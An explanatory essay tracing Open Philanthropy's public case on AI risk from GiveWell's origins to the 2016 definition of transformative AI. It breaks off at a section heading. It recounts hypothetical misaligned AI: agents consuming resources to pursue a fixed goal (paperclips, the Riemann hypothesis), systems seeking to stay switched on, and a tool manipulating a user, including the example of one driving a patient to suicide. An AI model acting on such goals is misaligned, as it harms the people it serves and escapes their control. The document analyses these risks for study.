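# How Open Philanthropy explained AI risk to donors and the public, from its first cause report to the "most important century" series and after

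## Who Open Philanthropy is and how it chooses causes

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation. For most of its history, it has given away the money of one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna. It has funded causes including pandemic preparedness, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform and scientific research, and since 2015 it has become one of the largest funders of work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence.

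It has also put unusual effort into explaining why. Its staff published a report on AI risk in 2015 and two long blog posts in 2016. From 2020 onwards they added forecasts and essays, and in the best known of these they argued that this could be the most important century in human history. Most foundations publish nothing of the kind. In *The most unorthodox big foundation in America*, a profile for a philanthropy magazine, the journalist Marc Gunther (2018) judged that few of the country's 86,000 or so grantmaking foundations stood as far from the mainstream.

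### From GiveWell to Open Philanthropy

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote many of these texts, graduated from Harvard in 2003 with a degree in social studies and went to work in hedge funds. He and a colleague there, Elie Hassenfeld, wanted to give to charity and help as many people as they could for the money. They could not find out how, because foundations told them little and some charities resented the questions. In 2007 the two founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them and publishes its research for anyone who wants to donate. Karnofsky told this story to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, a podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The host disclosed that Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation was 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

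Tuna and Moskovitz had the same problem but far more money to give. They founded Good Ventures in 2011, meaning to give away the vast majority of their wealth, and most of the people they consulted advised them to follow their passions. In *Our Story*, they recall an early conversation with Karnofsky as a turning point. He told them that iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability, is easy to prevent by adding iodine to salt, and they began to wonder how many other problems were like that.

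Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. That September GiveWell started a side project called GiveWell Labs. Karnofsky (2011) described it in *Announcing GiveWell Labs* as open to any giving opportunity, "no matter what form and what sector". GiveWell set aside about a quarter of its research time for the project, and donors committed at least $1 million before anyone knew what it would fund. By June 2012 GiveWell and Good Ventures planned to "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, though each kept full authority over its own resources.

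GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. At first this was only a brand with a website, and its staff still belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, wrote that "open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about the work. The project became legally independent on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy by then had such different methods that they would not have chosen to merge if they had first met then. He also did not want Open Philanthropy's more debatable bets to damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness and for avoiding controversy.

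The new organization was a limited liability company, which let it recommend investments in businesses, and possibly political contributions, as well as grants to charities. It employed the researchers and recommended the grants, but most of the money came from Good Ventures. Tuna and Moskovitz held two of the five seats on its board. According to Good Ventures, Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive in July 2023. He left in April 2024.

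### Why a funder with one main donor explains itself

Open Philanthropy did not have to persuade the public to fund it, because its main donors sat on its board. It published its reasoning anyway, partly because it inherited the practice from GiveWell, which had made its name that way, and partly because it hoped to reach other rich people. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 Stanford PACS interview, Tuna said that she and her husband had always meant the research to be "shared infrastructure" for any donor with similar principles. When they started out, she said, nothing like it existed for people with a lot of money and no fixed idea of where to give it.

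Open Philanthropy gave its fullest account of its intended readers in September 2016, when it cut back on what it published. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) first named other philanthropists, who might take "food for thought" from the reasoning. General readers could learn how the staff thought and decide whether that style of reasoning appealed to them. He expected less criticism of value from the public, because a general audience never saw enough of the case to find its flaws. Most useful criticism, he wrote, came from the specialists who knew each issue best. A misreading could also hurt Open Philanthropy's reputation, making it less attractive as an employer or partner.

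He gave AI as his example of how hard the explaining had become. He had spent more than 70 hours writing and revising the two blog posts of May 2016, and others had also put in time, yet the posts gave "only a broad outline" of thinking that rested on many private conversations with experts. He also knew that the subject could make Open Philanthropy look alarmist and hostile to technology to some readers, and infatuated with it to others. Two years earlier, Coefficient Giving's *Challenges of Transparency* had acknowledged that anything the organisation published could help or hurt its brand, and that it worked hard on tone as well as accuracy.

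Open Philanthropy's public texts are sincere attempts to give reasons, written by people who did not need to raise the money. But they were worded carefully for the public and do not give the full grounds for the decisions they defend, so they are only partial evidence of why those decisions were made. By 2016, staff recommended a grant in an internal document, and other staff wrote a public version once the decision-makers had approved the basic ideas.

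### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

A "cause", in Open Philanthropy's usage, is the field around a particular problem, such as preventing pandemics or reducing animal suffering. The staff regard the choice of causes as the most consequential decision a philanthropist makes, more so than the choice of grants within them. Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* sets out three criteria:

- **Importance.** How many individuals does the problem affect, and how deeply? How much good could a major breakthrough do? Lower odds of a global catastrophe count as good done, alongside better health, higher incomes and less suffering.
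- **Neglectedness.** How much attention does the problem already get, especially from other major philanthropists, relative to its importance?
- **Tractability.** Are there clear ways in which a funder could contribute to significant progress?

Lead poisoning is a useful example because there are figures for each test. On importance, Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) estimates that lead poisoning kills over 1.5 million people a year. It was also neglected. Before 2024, philanthropists spent only about $10–15 million a year on it, or at most ten dollars per death, while malaria and tuberculosis received about a hundred times as much. The evidence for tractability includes a follow-up study in Bangladesh, which found that blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after the authorities acted against lead in turmeric.

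Open Philanthropy looks for causes that are strong on "some combination" of these tests, so a very high score on one can make up for a poor score on another. By 2025 Coefficient Giving put significantly more weight on importance than it had a decade earlier, and somewhat less on tractability, which it had found hard to judge a few years ahead. This shift favours causes like AI risk, where the stakes could be enormous and no one can be sure what would help. There is no figure for AI comparable to the 1.5 million deaths, so the case for its importance has to rest on an argument about the future. This is why so much of Open Philanthropy's writing on the subject consists of forecasts.

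Open Philanthropy starts its research on a new cause with a shallow investigation, and its first AI report was one of these. The staff talk to a few experts, read some background material and ask what the problem is, what anyone could do about it and who else is working on it. If the answers look promising, a medium-depth investigation follows, with many more conversations and a proper review of the literature. Open Philanthropy may then look for a specialist to run a programme, and it will stay out of some fields if it cannot find the right person.

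### Expected value and hits-based giving

The expected value of a grant is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Open Philanthropy illustrates the idea with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

| Grant | Calculation | Expected deaths prevented |
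|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 × 500 | 500 |
| Long shot | (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) | 500 |

By this calculation the two grants are equally good, and the long shot would be better if its chance of success were 11%. A donor who makes one bet with a 10% chance of success will probably see it fail. Ten independent bets still have about a one in three chance of all failing (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). With fifty, that chance drops to about half of one per cent. So the approach suits a patient funder that can afford to make many bets and have most of them fail.

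Open Philanthropy calls its approach hits-based giving, by analogy with venture capital, where one enormous success can pay for many failed companies. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, said Open Philanthropy was open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail. He cited historical examples as evidence that philanthropy has produced hits. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was, by one historian's account, the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky chose the cases for the size of their effects, whether good or bad, and conceded that there might be survivorship bias, since fewer books are written about failed gambles.

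Karnofsky described the approach's awkward consequences. A funder looking for hits cannot insist on strong evidence, because gathering evidence takes money and a neglected field has had little. It cannot simply defer to experts or conventional wisdom either, though he thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed. It should not expect to justify every grant in writing, and it must accept some risk of becoming an echo chamber. Karnofsky belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and he shared a house with friends from it. He did not want a rule that stopped him from taking their advice. As safeguards, he suggested disclosing such ties to decision-makers, looking for the best counter-arguments, and getting the views of staff who had no connection to the grantee.

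He expected outsiders to find some of the resulting grants overconfident and underinformed, and he admitted that they might be right. Outsiders can't easily tell, because people are sceptical of both brilliant unpopular ideas and foolish ones. Calculating the expected benefit doesn't help, because it depends on a chance of success that nobody can measure in advance. If the true chance in the example is 1% instead of 10%, the long shot prevents 50 deaths on average, a tenth of what the safe grant achieves. Making many bets also gives little protection when they all rest on one contested idea. Fifty grants that assume powerful AI will arrive within decades could all fail if that assumption is wrong.

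### Machine learning, misalignment and global catastrophe

Three terms recur in Open Philanthropy's writing about AI. The first is machine learning, the method behind nearly all modern AI systems. Programmers give a program a very large set of adjustable numbers instead of writing out the rules for a task. They then run it on examples, changing the numbers slightly after each attempt so that later attempts improve. The finished system may work well even if its makers cannot explain how.

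Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme in its early years, asked in a talk whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) separates this question from how governments and other powerful actors might react to such systems. A misaligned system need not be stupid or malicious. If a company trains a program to keep people watching videos, and the program learns that outrage keeps them watching, it has done what the training rewarded, but the goal was flawed. The worry about advanced AI is that a far more capable system might pursue a flawed goal in the same way, and that people might be unable to stop it.

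Open Philanthropy classes both AI and pandemics as global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could, at worst, do severe harm across the whole world. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that philanthropists should care about such risks because nobody else has much incentive to. He said neither governments nor companies gain by worrying about very unlikely, very bad outcomes. This is a reason to think the risks are neglected, but it doesn't establish how likely they are.

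### The main texts and their dates

Open Philanthropy made its case on AI risk in two steps, though accounts of it often mention a single "2016 report". The cause report, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015), concluded that the risks were plausible enough, and the stakes large enough, to favour preparing for them. In May 2016, Karnofsky argued in two blog posts for making AI risk a major priority. The second post is easy to confuse with the cause report because it has the same title, with the subtitle "The Philanthropic Opportunity" added. Open Philanthropy's web page about its AI grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also has this title and refers readers to the 2016 post for the reasons.

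The two-step version is slightly simplified. Open Philanthropy had already called AI risk a priority in a March 2015 update, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which describes a $1,186,000 grant for research on AI safety and related questions. In May 2016, Open Philanthropy committed more strongly to the cause, and Karnofsky defended that commitment at greater length.

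- **11 August 2015:** the cause report on AI risk, with the exact day from Open Philanthropy's *Research Reports*.
- **4 April 2016:** Karnofsky's post on hits-based giving.
- **May 2016:** Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.
- **May 2016:** Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the post with the added subtitle, argues for the new priority.
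- **6 September 2016:** Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, explains how he changed his mind.
- **2020:** Ajeya Cotra's draft report forecasts transformative AI by comparing the computation needed to train it with quantities from biology.
- **April to June 2021:** Tom Davidson's report asks whether AI could make the world economy grow much faster; the dates come from a newsletter by Open Philanthropy (2021).
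- **July to September 2021:** Karnofsky's "most important century" series appears on his blog, Cold Takes.

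## 2007 to 2015: from doubt to the first report on AI risk

Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and he stayed sceptical for most of the next seven years. The people who told him about it passed on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the small charity where Yudkowsky worked. (The charity became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.)

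In a 2010 post for GiveWell, he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell's readers kept asking about it, and once GiveWell Labs was open to any kind of giving, he could no longer reply that AI lay outside GiveWell's scope.

Karnofsky gave his full answer in May 2012. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* set out three objections to the Institute's argument and a long list of doubts about the Institute itself. He posted it only on Less Wrong, a forum about rationality and AI, because he believed everyone who cared would see it there. Cari Tuna, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, all read a draft. Muehlhauser replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute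 had never clearly answered in writing.

### The case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky summarised the Institute's argument as follows. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every way that matters. It will probably have a "utility function", a rule that scores every possible state of the world, and it will act to get the highest score it can. People will not be able to stop it. What people value is a tiny part of what such a rule could score highly, so unless the designers take great care, the AGI will pursue something else and in effect wipe humanity out. The Institute therefore wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI before anyone built an AGI.

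Karnofsky thought an AGI built on such a theory would still be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument for the Institute's design. The programmers might have chosen the wrong values, or expressed the right ones wrongly. The system's model of the world might contain a flaw that showed only after the system had changed its surroundings. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts still find mistakes in proofs that a scheme is secure, or in the definition of security those proofs use. He thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and that this one could not be tested beforehand.

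He also thought the scenario was more specific than it looked, because it required a sudden jump to general AI, whereas specialised programs were already overtaking people in one field after another. These programs might change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

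Both figures were intuitions, and Karnofsky admitted that he had no rigorous argument for the first. He agreed with the Institute that a very powerful AI acting on its own would probably be a disaster, but he did not see why anyone would have to build one.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's example of a safer kind of AI was Google Maps. The program considers many possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Google Maps has no reason to trick anyone, because it has no goal that a driver's obedience would serve. Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool, and a program that carries out its own plans an agent. The difference lies in one step:

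| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Work out which action would score highest | Show people that action, its likely effects and the alternatives |
| Agent | Work out which action would score highest | Carry out that action |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can always choose the tool. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this, and that AGI probably would too. People could then use a tool-AGI to study how to make agents safe, and test a utility function before giving it to anything that could act. He argued that by assuming AGI had to be an agent, the Institute was encouraging a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development.

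Some people had replied to Karnofsky that they expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop. Others pointed out that a tool might need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that it could report which data it needed and why. He was less sure that people would refrain from building agents, since an agent might help its makers gain power over their rivals. But he argued that anyone reckless enough to build one for that reason would also ignore the Institute's safety theory, so security measures would help more.

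A month later, Yudkowsky (2012) argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that turning the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a working program would raise most of the same problems as building an agent. A planner for hard problems cannot check every possible plan, so it has to take shortcuts, and its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on the goal. Yudkowsky gave the example of Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 30 years to find a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves, and they had to do original mathematics and write new code. A tool that outdid them would have to be capable of the same work, so it would be much more powerful than a route planner.

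The user also has to understand the answer. Suppose the machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. No human can verify how the protein will fold, so the user has to trust the recommendation. The designers could require explanations that people find convincing, but then the machine would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from a Less Wrong commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine tells him that he will certainly die soon. The answer fulfills his request because it drives him to suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

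Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about existing software. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them. People notice the programs that require their approval and overlook the rest. Engineers leave out human approval when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. This gives ordinary, careful companies a reason to build agents, which Karnofsky had overlooked in his reply about reckless programmers.

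In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more exact by basing it on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. His version would calculate the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, and people would act on it only once it looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs. He said its internal models might describe the world in terms of atoms or of something no human has thought of, and that nobody knew how to translate them. Printing the policy in readable form would therefore, he argued, require solving one of the hardest parts of the problem.

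Yudkowsky's strongest point is that reading a plan before anyone carries it out is a good safeguard only if the reader can judge the plan, so it works poorly when the planner is far cleverer than the reader. He did not show that tools are as dangerous as agents, and he left open whether a tool might turn out to be the best design.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Karnofsky doubted the Institute as an organisation too. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and it seemed reluctant to set itself tests that it might fail. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, on an annual budget of $541,080. Some supporters accepted much of this and argued instead that the goal was so important that the Institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny.

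Karnofsky considered this a form of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about expected value that Yudkowsky had named. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a thousand trillion lives if you hand it over. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth. Multiplying the lives by the probability gives an average of 1,000 lives saved, which makes handing over the wallet better than almost any charity. If you lower the probability, he can promise to save more lives. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation, though they disagree about what.

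From 2011, Karnofsky argued that donors should treat such a calculation as a very unreliable measurement and adjust it towards what charities usually achieve, with larger adjustments for rougher guesses. The Institute's leading figures also rejected the argument from tiny chances and thought people should support the Institute only if its case was strong. On this point, Karnofsky disagreed with some of the Institute's supporters, and his objection left open how likely an AI catastrophe was. He returned to the worry about tiny chances in May 2016, when he argued that the relevant probabilities were not tiny.

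His 2012 verdict was against one charity and its theory. He still called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising field for philanthropy and planned to investigate it. He advised donors determined to give to the cause to put the money in a fund and wait for better organisations. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply from the Institute.

### How Karnofsky read the experts' silence

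By September 2016 Karnofsky had become an advocate of the cause. He summarised how this happened in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), and at greater length in a personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Much of it concerns people who had not spoken up.

In 2012, Karnofsky assumed that any really important topic had a community of experts somewhere. Hardly any AI researchers endorsed the Institute's worries, so he inferred that they had strong counter-arguments and weren't bothering to state them. He guessed that their main counter-argument was the distinction between tools and agents. The researchers' lack of support gave him a reason for doubt that did not depend on his own grasp of the subject. By early 2015 he had concluded that most of the experts had never seriously considered the question.

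He began to doubt his first reading after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. His friends there said their colleagues were uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, but had no particular reason for dismissing them. GiveWell started its investigation in January 2014, and by June he was guessing that researchers were neglecting a problem that might deserve action.

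The biggest surprise was the reception of *Superintelligence*, a book the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, found its message much like the Institute's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it won much praise. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. The critics did not persuade Karnofsky, and none he read used his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

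In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with threats to humanity, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Open Philanthropy sent representatives. Afterwards, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but the letter and the reports from the conference together convinced him that the strong counter-arguments he had imagined did not exist.

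Technical progress had meanwhile weakened Karnofsky's best objection. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward, so this method may make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large networks of adjustable numbers, produces systems whose reasoning people can rarely follow. Karnofsky had expected a tool to display its reasoning clearly, and he now thought that much less likely. He also thought MIRI was better run than before. He listed his changing social circle as a minor influence; one of his housemates had worked at Bostrom's institute.

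### Other explanations for the silence

Some experts had addressed the risk. In 2008 the main American association of AI researchers (AAAI) convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the well-known researchers Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. The panel wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, but it also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. The interim report gives hardly any of the panel's reasons, however, so it does little to show that the panel had a strong argument against these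 worries.

GiveWell interviewed two of the panellists in 2014. One was Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he said advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He pointed out that criminals gain from writing viruses, but researchers have little to gain from building an AI that threatens society. He still believed the long-run questions deserved at least a little thought.

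Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University saw no evidence that runaway self-improvement was likely. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), a learning assistant he had worked on filled its disk drives within about a week, and he expected memory limits to stop such systems from improving exponentially. But he also compared AI researchers to the developers of jet propulsion, who were not necessarily the right people to judge whether others would use it for speed records or for bombers. This fits Karnofsky's later view that no existing field is "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk.

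Dietterich also mentioned that funding agencies were less interested in safety than in making systems more capable, which could keep researchers off the subject whatever they privately believed. Many may also have thought the danger real but distant. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency in 2008 and 2009 and had found outside warnings alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds. His main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. If he was right, many researchers had been unconcerned because progress was slow, and they reconsidered when it sped up.

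A later survey of 111 people with experience in AI gives some support to Karnofsky's reading (Field 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Of these, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned knew the least about such ideas. Opinions fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, much as in the 2012 argument. But only about 10% of those invited replied, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern could explain their knowledge rather than the other way round. Also, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, an objection about timing that someone could hold after careful thought.

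Karnofsky was probably right that researchers were not holding back a decisive argument, because by 2015 plenty of people had asked for one. But he went too far if he put their doubts down to inattention alone. Several had considered the question briefly and judged the danger remote, and their judgment carries some weight even without a detailed argument. Poor counter-arguments also do not make the original argument sound. Karnofsky was not certain he had been right to change his mind, and he sympathised with people who still held his old view.

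### The 2015 cause report

GiveWell published its report on AI risk that August and warned that it had researched and vetted the subject less thoroughly than its recommended charities. The report's central claim was that people might plausibly build systems this century that can do many or even all human mental tasks. Like the 2016 posts, the report covered both accidents and deliberate misuse.

GiveWell took its account of accidents mainly from Bostrom. AI might go quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, and the result could be an extremely powerful agent with the wrong goals. Bostrom had two deliberately simple illustrations:

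- **The Riemann hypothesis.** People give an AI the goal of settling this famous conjecture about prime numbers. It converts the solar system into computing equipment, including the atoms of whoever wanted the answer.
- **Paperclips.** People give an AI that manages a factory the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips.

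Both AIs understand their instructions. They are dangerous because they pursue exactly the goal they were given, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, which people also need. GiveWell thought these particular stories were unlikely but the general pattern was plausible. Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so a system can do this without consuming the solar system. That doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, which is about a much more powerful agent, not yet built, that pursues the answer without limit.

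To make the danger more believable, GiveWell compared AI with the rise of humans. Our ancestors became somewhat more intelligent over a short evolutionary period, and the welfare of other species now depends largely on what people do. Machines with a similar advantage might put humans in the same position by competing for resources, without any malice. GiveWell admitted that it had not documented the factual claims behind this comparison. The comparison gives a reason to think that intelligence brings power, but it doesn't show which goals a machine would have. GiveWell offered only an impression about goals, which was that machine learning had made much more progress in acquiring knowledge than in acquiring suitable values. Open Philanthropy's staff set out a much fuller argument for misalignment after 2021.

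GiveWell thought misuse might be just as important. Governments could use AI to analyse surveillance data on a vast scale, or to run military strategy. One country's fear that another would gain such an advantage might be enough to upset nuclear deterrence. Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu and a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that this was one of the most serious and least studied risks. The section relied on conversations with him, and he reviewed and approved parts of it.

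A list of uncertainties followed:

- Nobody knew when AI would match human abilities.
- Narrower systems might transform the world first, and change the risks in the process.
- Useful tools might come before agents, as Karnofsky had argued in 2012.
- Greater intelligence might bring limited advantages, or an AI might simply tamper with its own reward signal.
- Progress from below human level to above it might be slow. Chess programs took decades to get from the level of a strong human player to beating everyone.

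GiveWell concluded that such extreme uncertainty, together with plausible risks and enormous stakes, favoured preparing. This resembles the reasoning that Karnofsky had called Pascal's mugging. The difference depends on how plausible the risks were, and GiveWell gave no probability for them. The closest figure it gave came from a survey in which many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions within ten years, but this was a forecast of AI's capabilities rather than of the chance of catastrophe.

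Its use of the open letter was weaker, because GiveWell took the letter as support for its case whatever the signatories had meant. If they meant to support research on loss of control, GiveWell saw a reason to take the problem seriously. If they had signed without meaning that, GiveWell saw a sign that experts were not paying attention, which it also considered a reason for concern.

Some of the report reads as reassurance to people who work in AI. GiveWell thought the risks and policy options were so poorly understood that "advocating for regulation would be premature". It expected careful study to prevent bad regulation more often than cause it. It also guessed that if computer scientists seemed to be taking safety seriously, other people would see less need for regulation.

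GiveWell recommended that readers new to the subject read *Superintelligence* or two informal posts on Tim Urban's blog, Wait But Why, which largely tried to summarise the book for laypeople. It did not endorse everything in either. It also sent readers to *The Myth of AI*, a discussion on the website Edge in which critics responded to Bostrom, and asked them to compare the two sides. GiveWell itself found the critics largely unconvincing. It agreed with Russell that many of them were attacking stories about conscious machines with hostile emotions, when the worry was about machines that faithfully pursue a badly chosen goal.

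### Was the field still neglected?

The report's list of organisations shows how small the field was in 2015:

| Organisation | Money, as GiveWell reported it |
|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,237,557 in revenue for 2014 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | About $1 million budget for 2013 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | No figure; new |
| Future of Life Institute, Boston | No figure; new |
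| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, Stanford | No figure; new |

Not all of this money went to AI, since the Oxford, Cambridge and Boston groups also worked on other threats to humanity. But Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, about ten times the annual budget of either established group. Karnofsky worried that the events that had persuaded him had also persuaded everyone else, and that work on AI risk might no longer need Open Philanthropy's money.

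The Future of Life Institute invited grant proposals on how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to keep it under human control, who should be liable for its mistakes, and how a society with few jobs could flourish. It received about 300 applications for nearly $100 million in total, roughly ten times Musk's gift. Some applicants may not have cared much about the cause, and some of the topics had little to do with catastrophe, but some researchers were clearly willing to do the work if someone paid for it. Open Philanthropy studied the programme closely and added its own grant to Musk's money.

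GiveWell still saw a case for waiting, because the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away and later researchers, with a clearer view of the danger, might make early work redundant. But it also argued that a research field takes years to mature and that powerful AI might arrive sooner than expected. Later in 2015, Open Philanthropy contracted Daniel Dewey to survey the whole field. Over the same period, Karnofsky significantly changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might come, which made the cause more attractive to him.

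## May 2016: defining transformative AI and estimating when it might come

On 6 May 2016, in the first of two posts that month, Karnofsky defined transformative AI and gave a numerical estimate of how soon it might arrive. He discussed its dangers, and what a funder could do about them, in the second.

The definition came from asking how large an effect a cause could have. In American policy, Open Philanthropy's staff had considered reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky now asked whether anything they worked on could compare with the most significant developments in history, by which he meant the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought most causes could not, but he saw a serious possibility that AI could.

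### What counts as transformative

Roughly, transformative AI is AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to" one of those two revolutions, or a more significant one. Karnofsky knew that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a detailed definition. AI has to meet only one of its three conditions:

- **Science.** AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that people later see as the main cause of such a transition.
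- **Work.** AI systems could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages. They would have to do them unaided, for about what it costs to employ people.
- **AI-centred technology.** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology that consists largely of AI becomes the main cause of such a transition.

Karnofsky required that the AI scientists be able to work alone because that ability clearly separated them from the software of 2016. They didn't have to work alone in practice, and he thought they might progress faster alongside people.

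Neither definition strictly implies the other. If AI could do most jobs cheaply but governments banned companies from using it, it would meet the detailed definition's work condition but not the rough definition. The detailed definition also depends on the rough one more than it seems to. An outsider could measure only the work condition, because the conditions for science and for AI-centred technology still require someone to judge whether a change on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened.

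Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be broader than three other terms in use at the time. A superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, greatly outperforms people in virtually every field. Artificial general intelligence can do any intellectual task that a person can. High-level machine intelligence can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. All three require wide-ranging ability, but transformative AI does not. For example, a system might read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments so well that technology advances as dramatically as it did in the industrial revolution. That system would be transformative even if it fit none of the other three terms because it could not teach a class or negotiate a contract.

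A machine that could do every job but cost far more than human workers would fail the work condition. Karnofsky (2016) pointed this out in a footnote to *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the post for an effective altruism forum, but thought it hardly mattered because computing usually gets cheaper quickly.

Defining transformative AI by its effects lets a funder ignore debates about whether machines are conscious or think like people. It also lets the funder consider narrow but dangerous systems, such as those that greatly improve surveillance. Because AI could meet the definition in many ways, most of which don't require copying the whole human mind, an early arrival is more likely.

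But the term is hard to use consistently. Muehlhauser later acknowledged in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, and that this was understandable. Open Philanthropy's own writers also changed the definition. For her 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI in terms of economic growth. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, so she took the term to mean software that could speed up growth tenfold again. That would raise growth from today's 2–3% a year to 20–30%, and the world economy would double in about four years. A year later, Karnofsky used a much looser phrase in *Forecasting transformative AI*, "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future".

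These wordings can lead to very different dates. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Matthew Barnett quoted Cotra's version and gave about 2045 as his median date for it. Someone using the looser phrase could reasonably name a much earlier year without disagreeing with him about the technology.

### At least 10% by 2036

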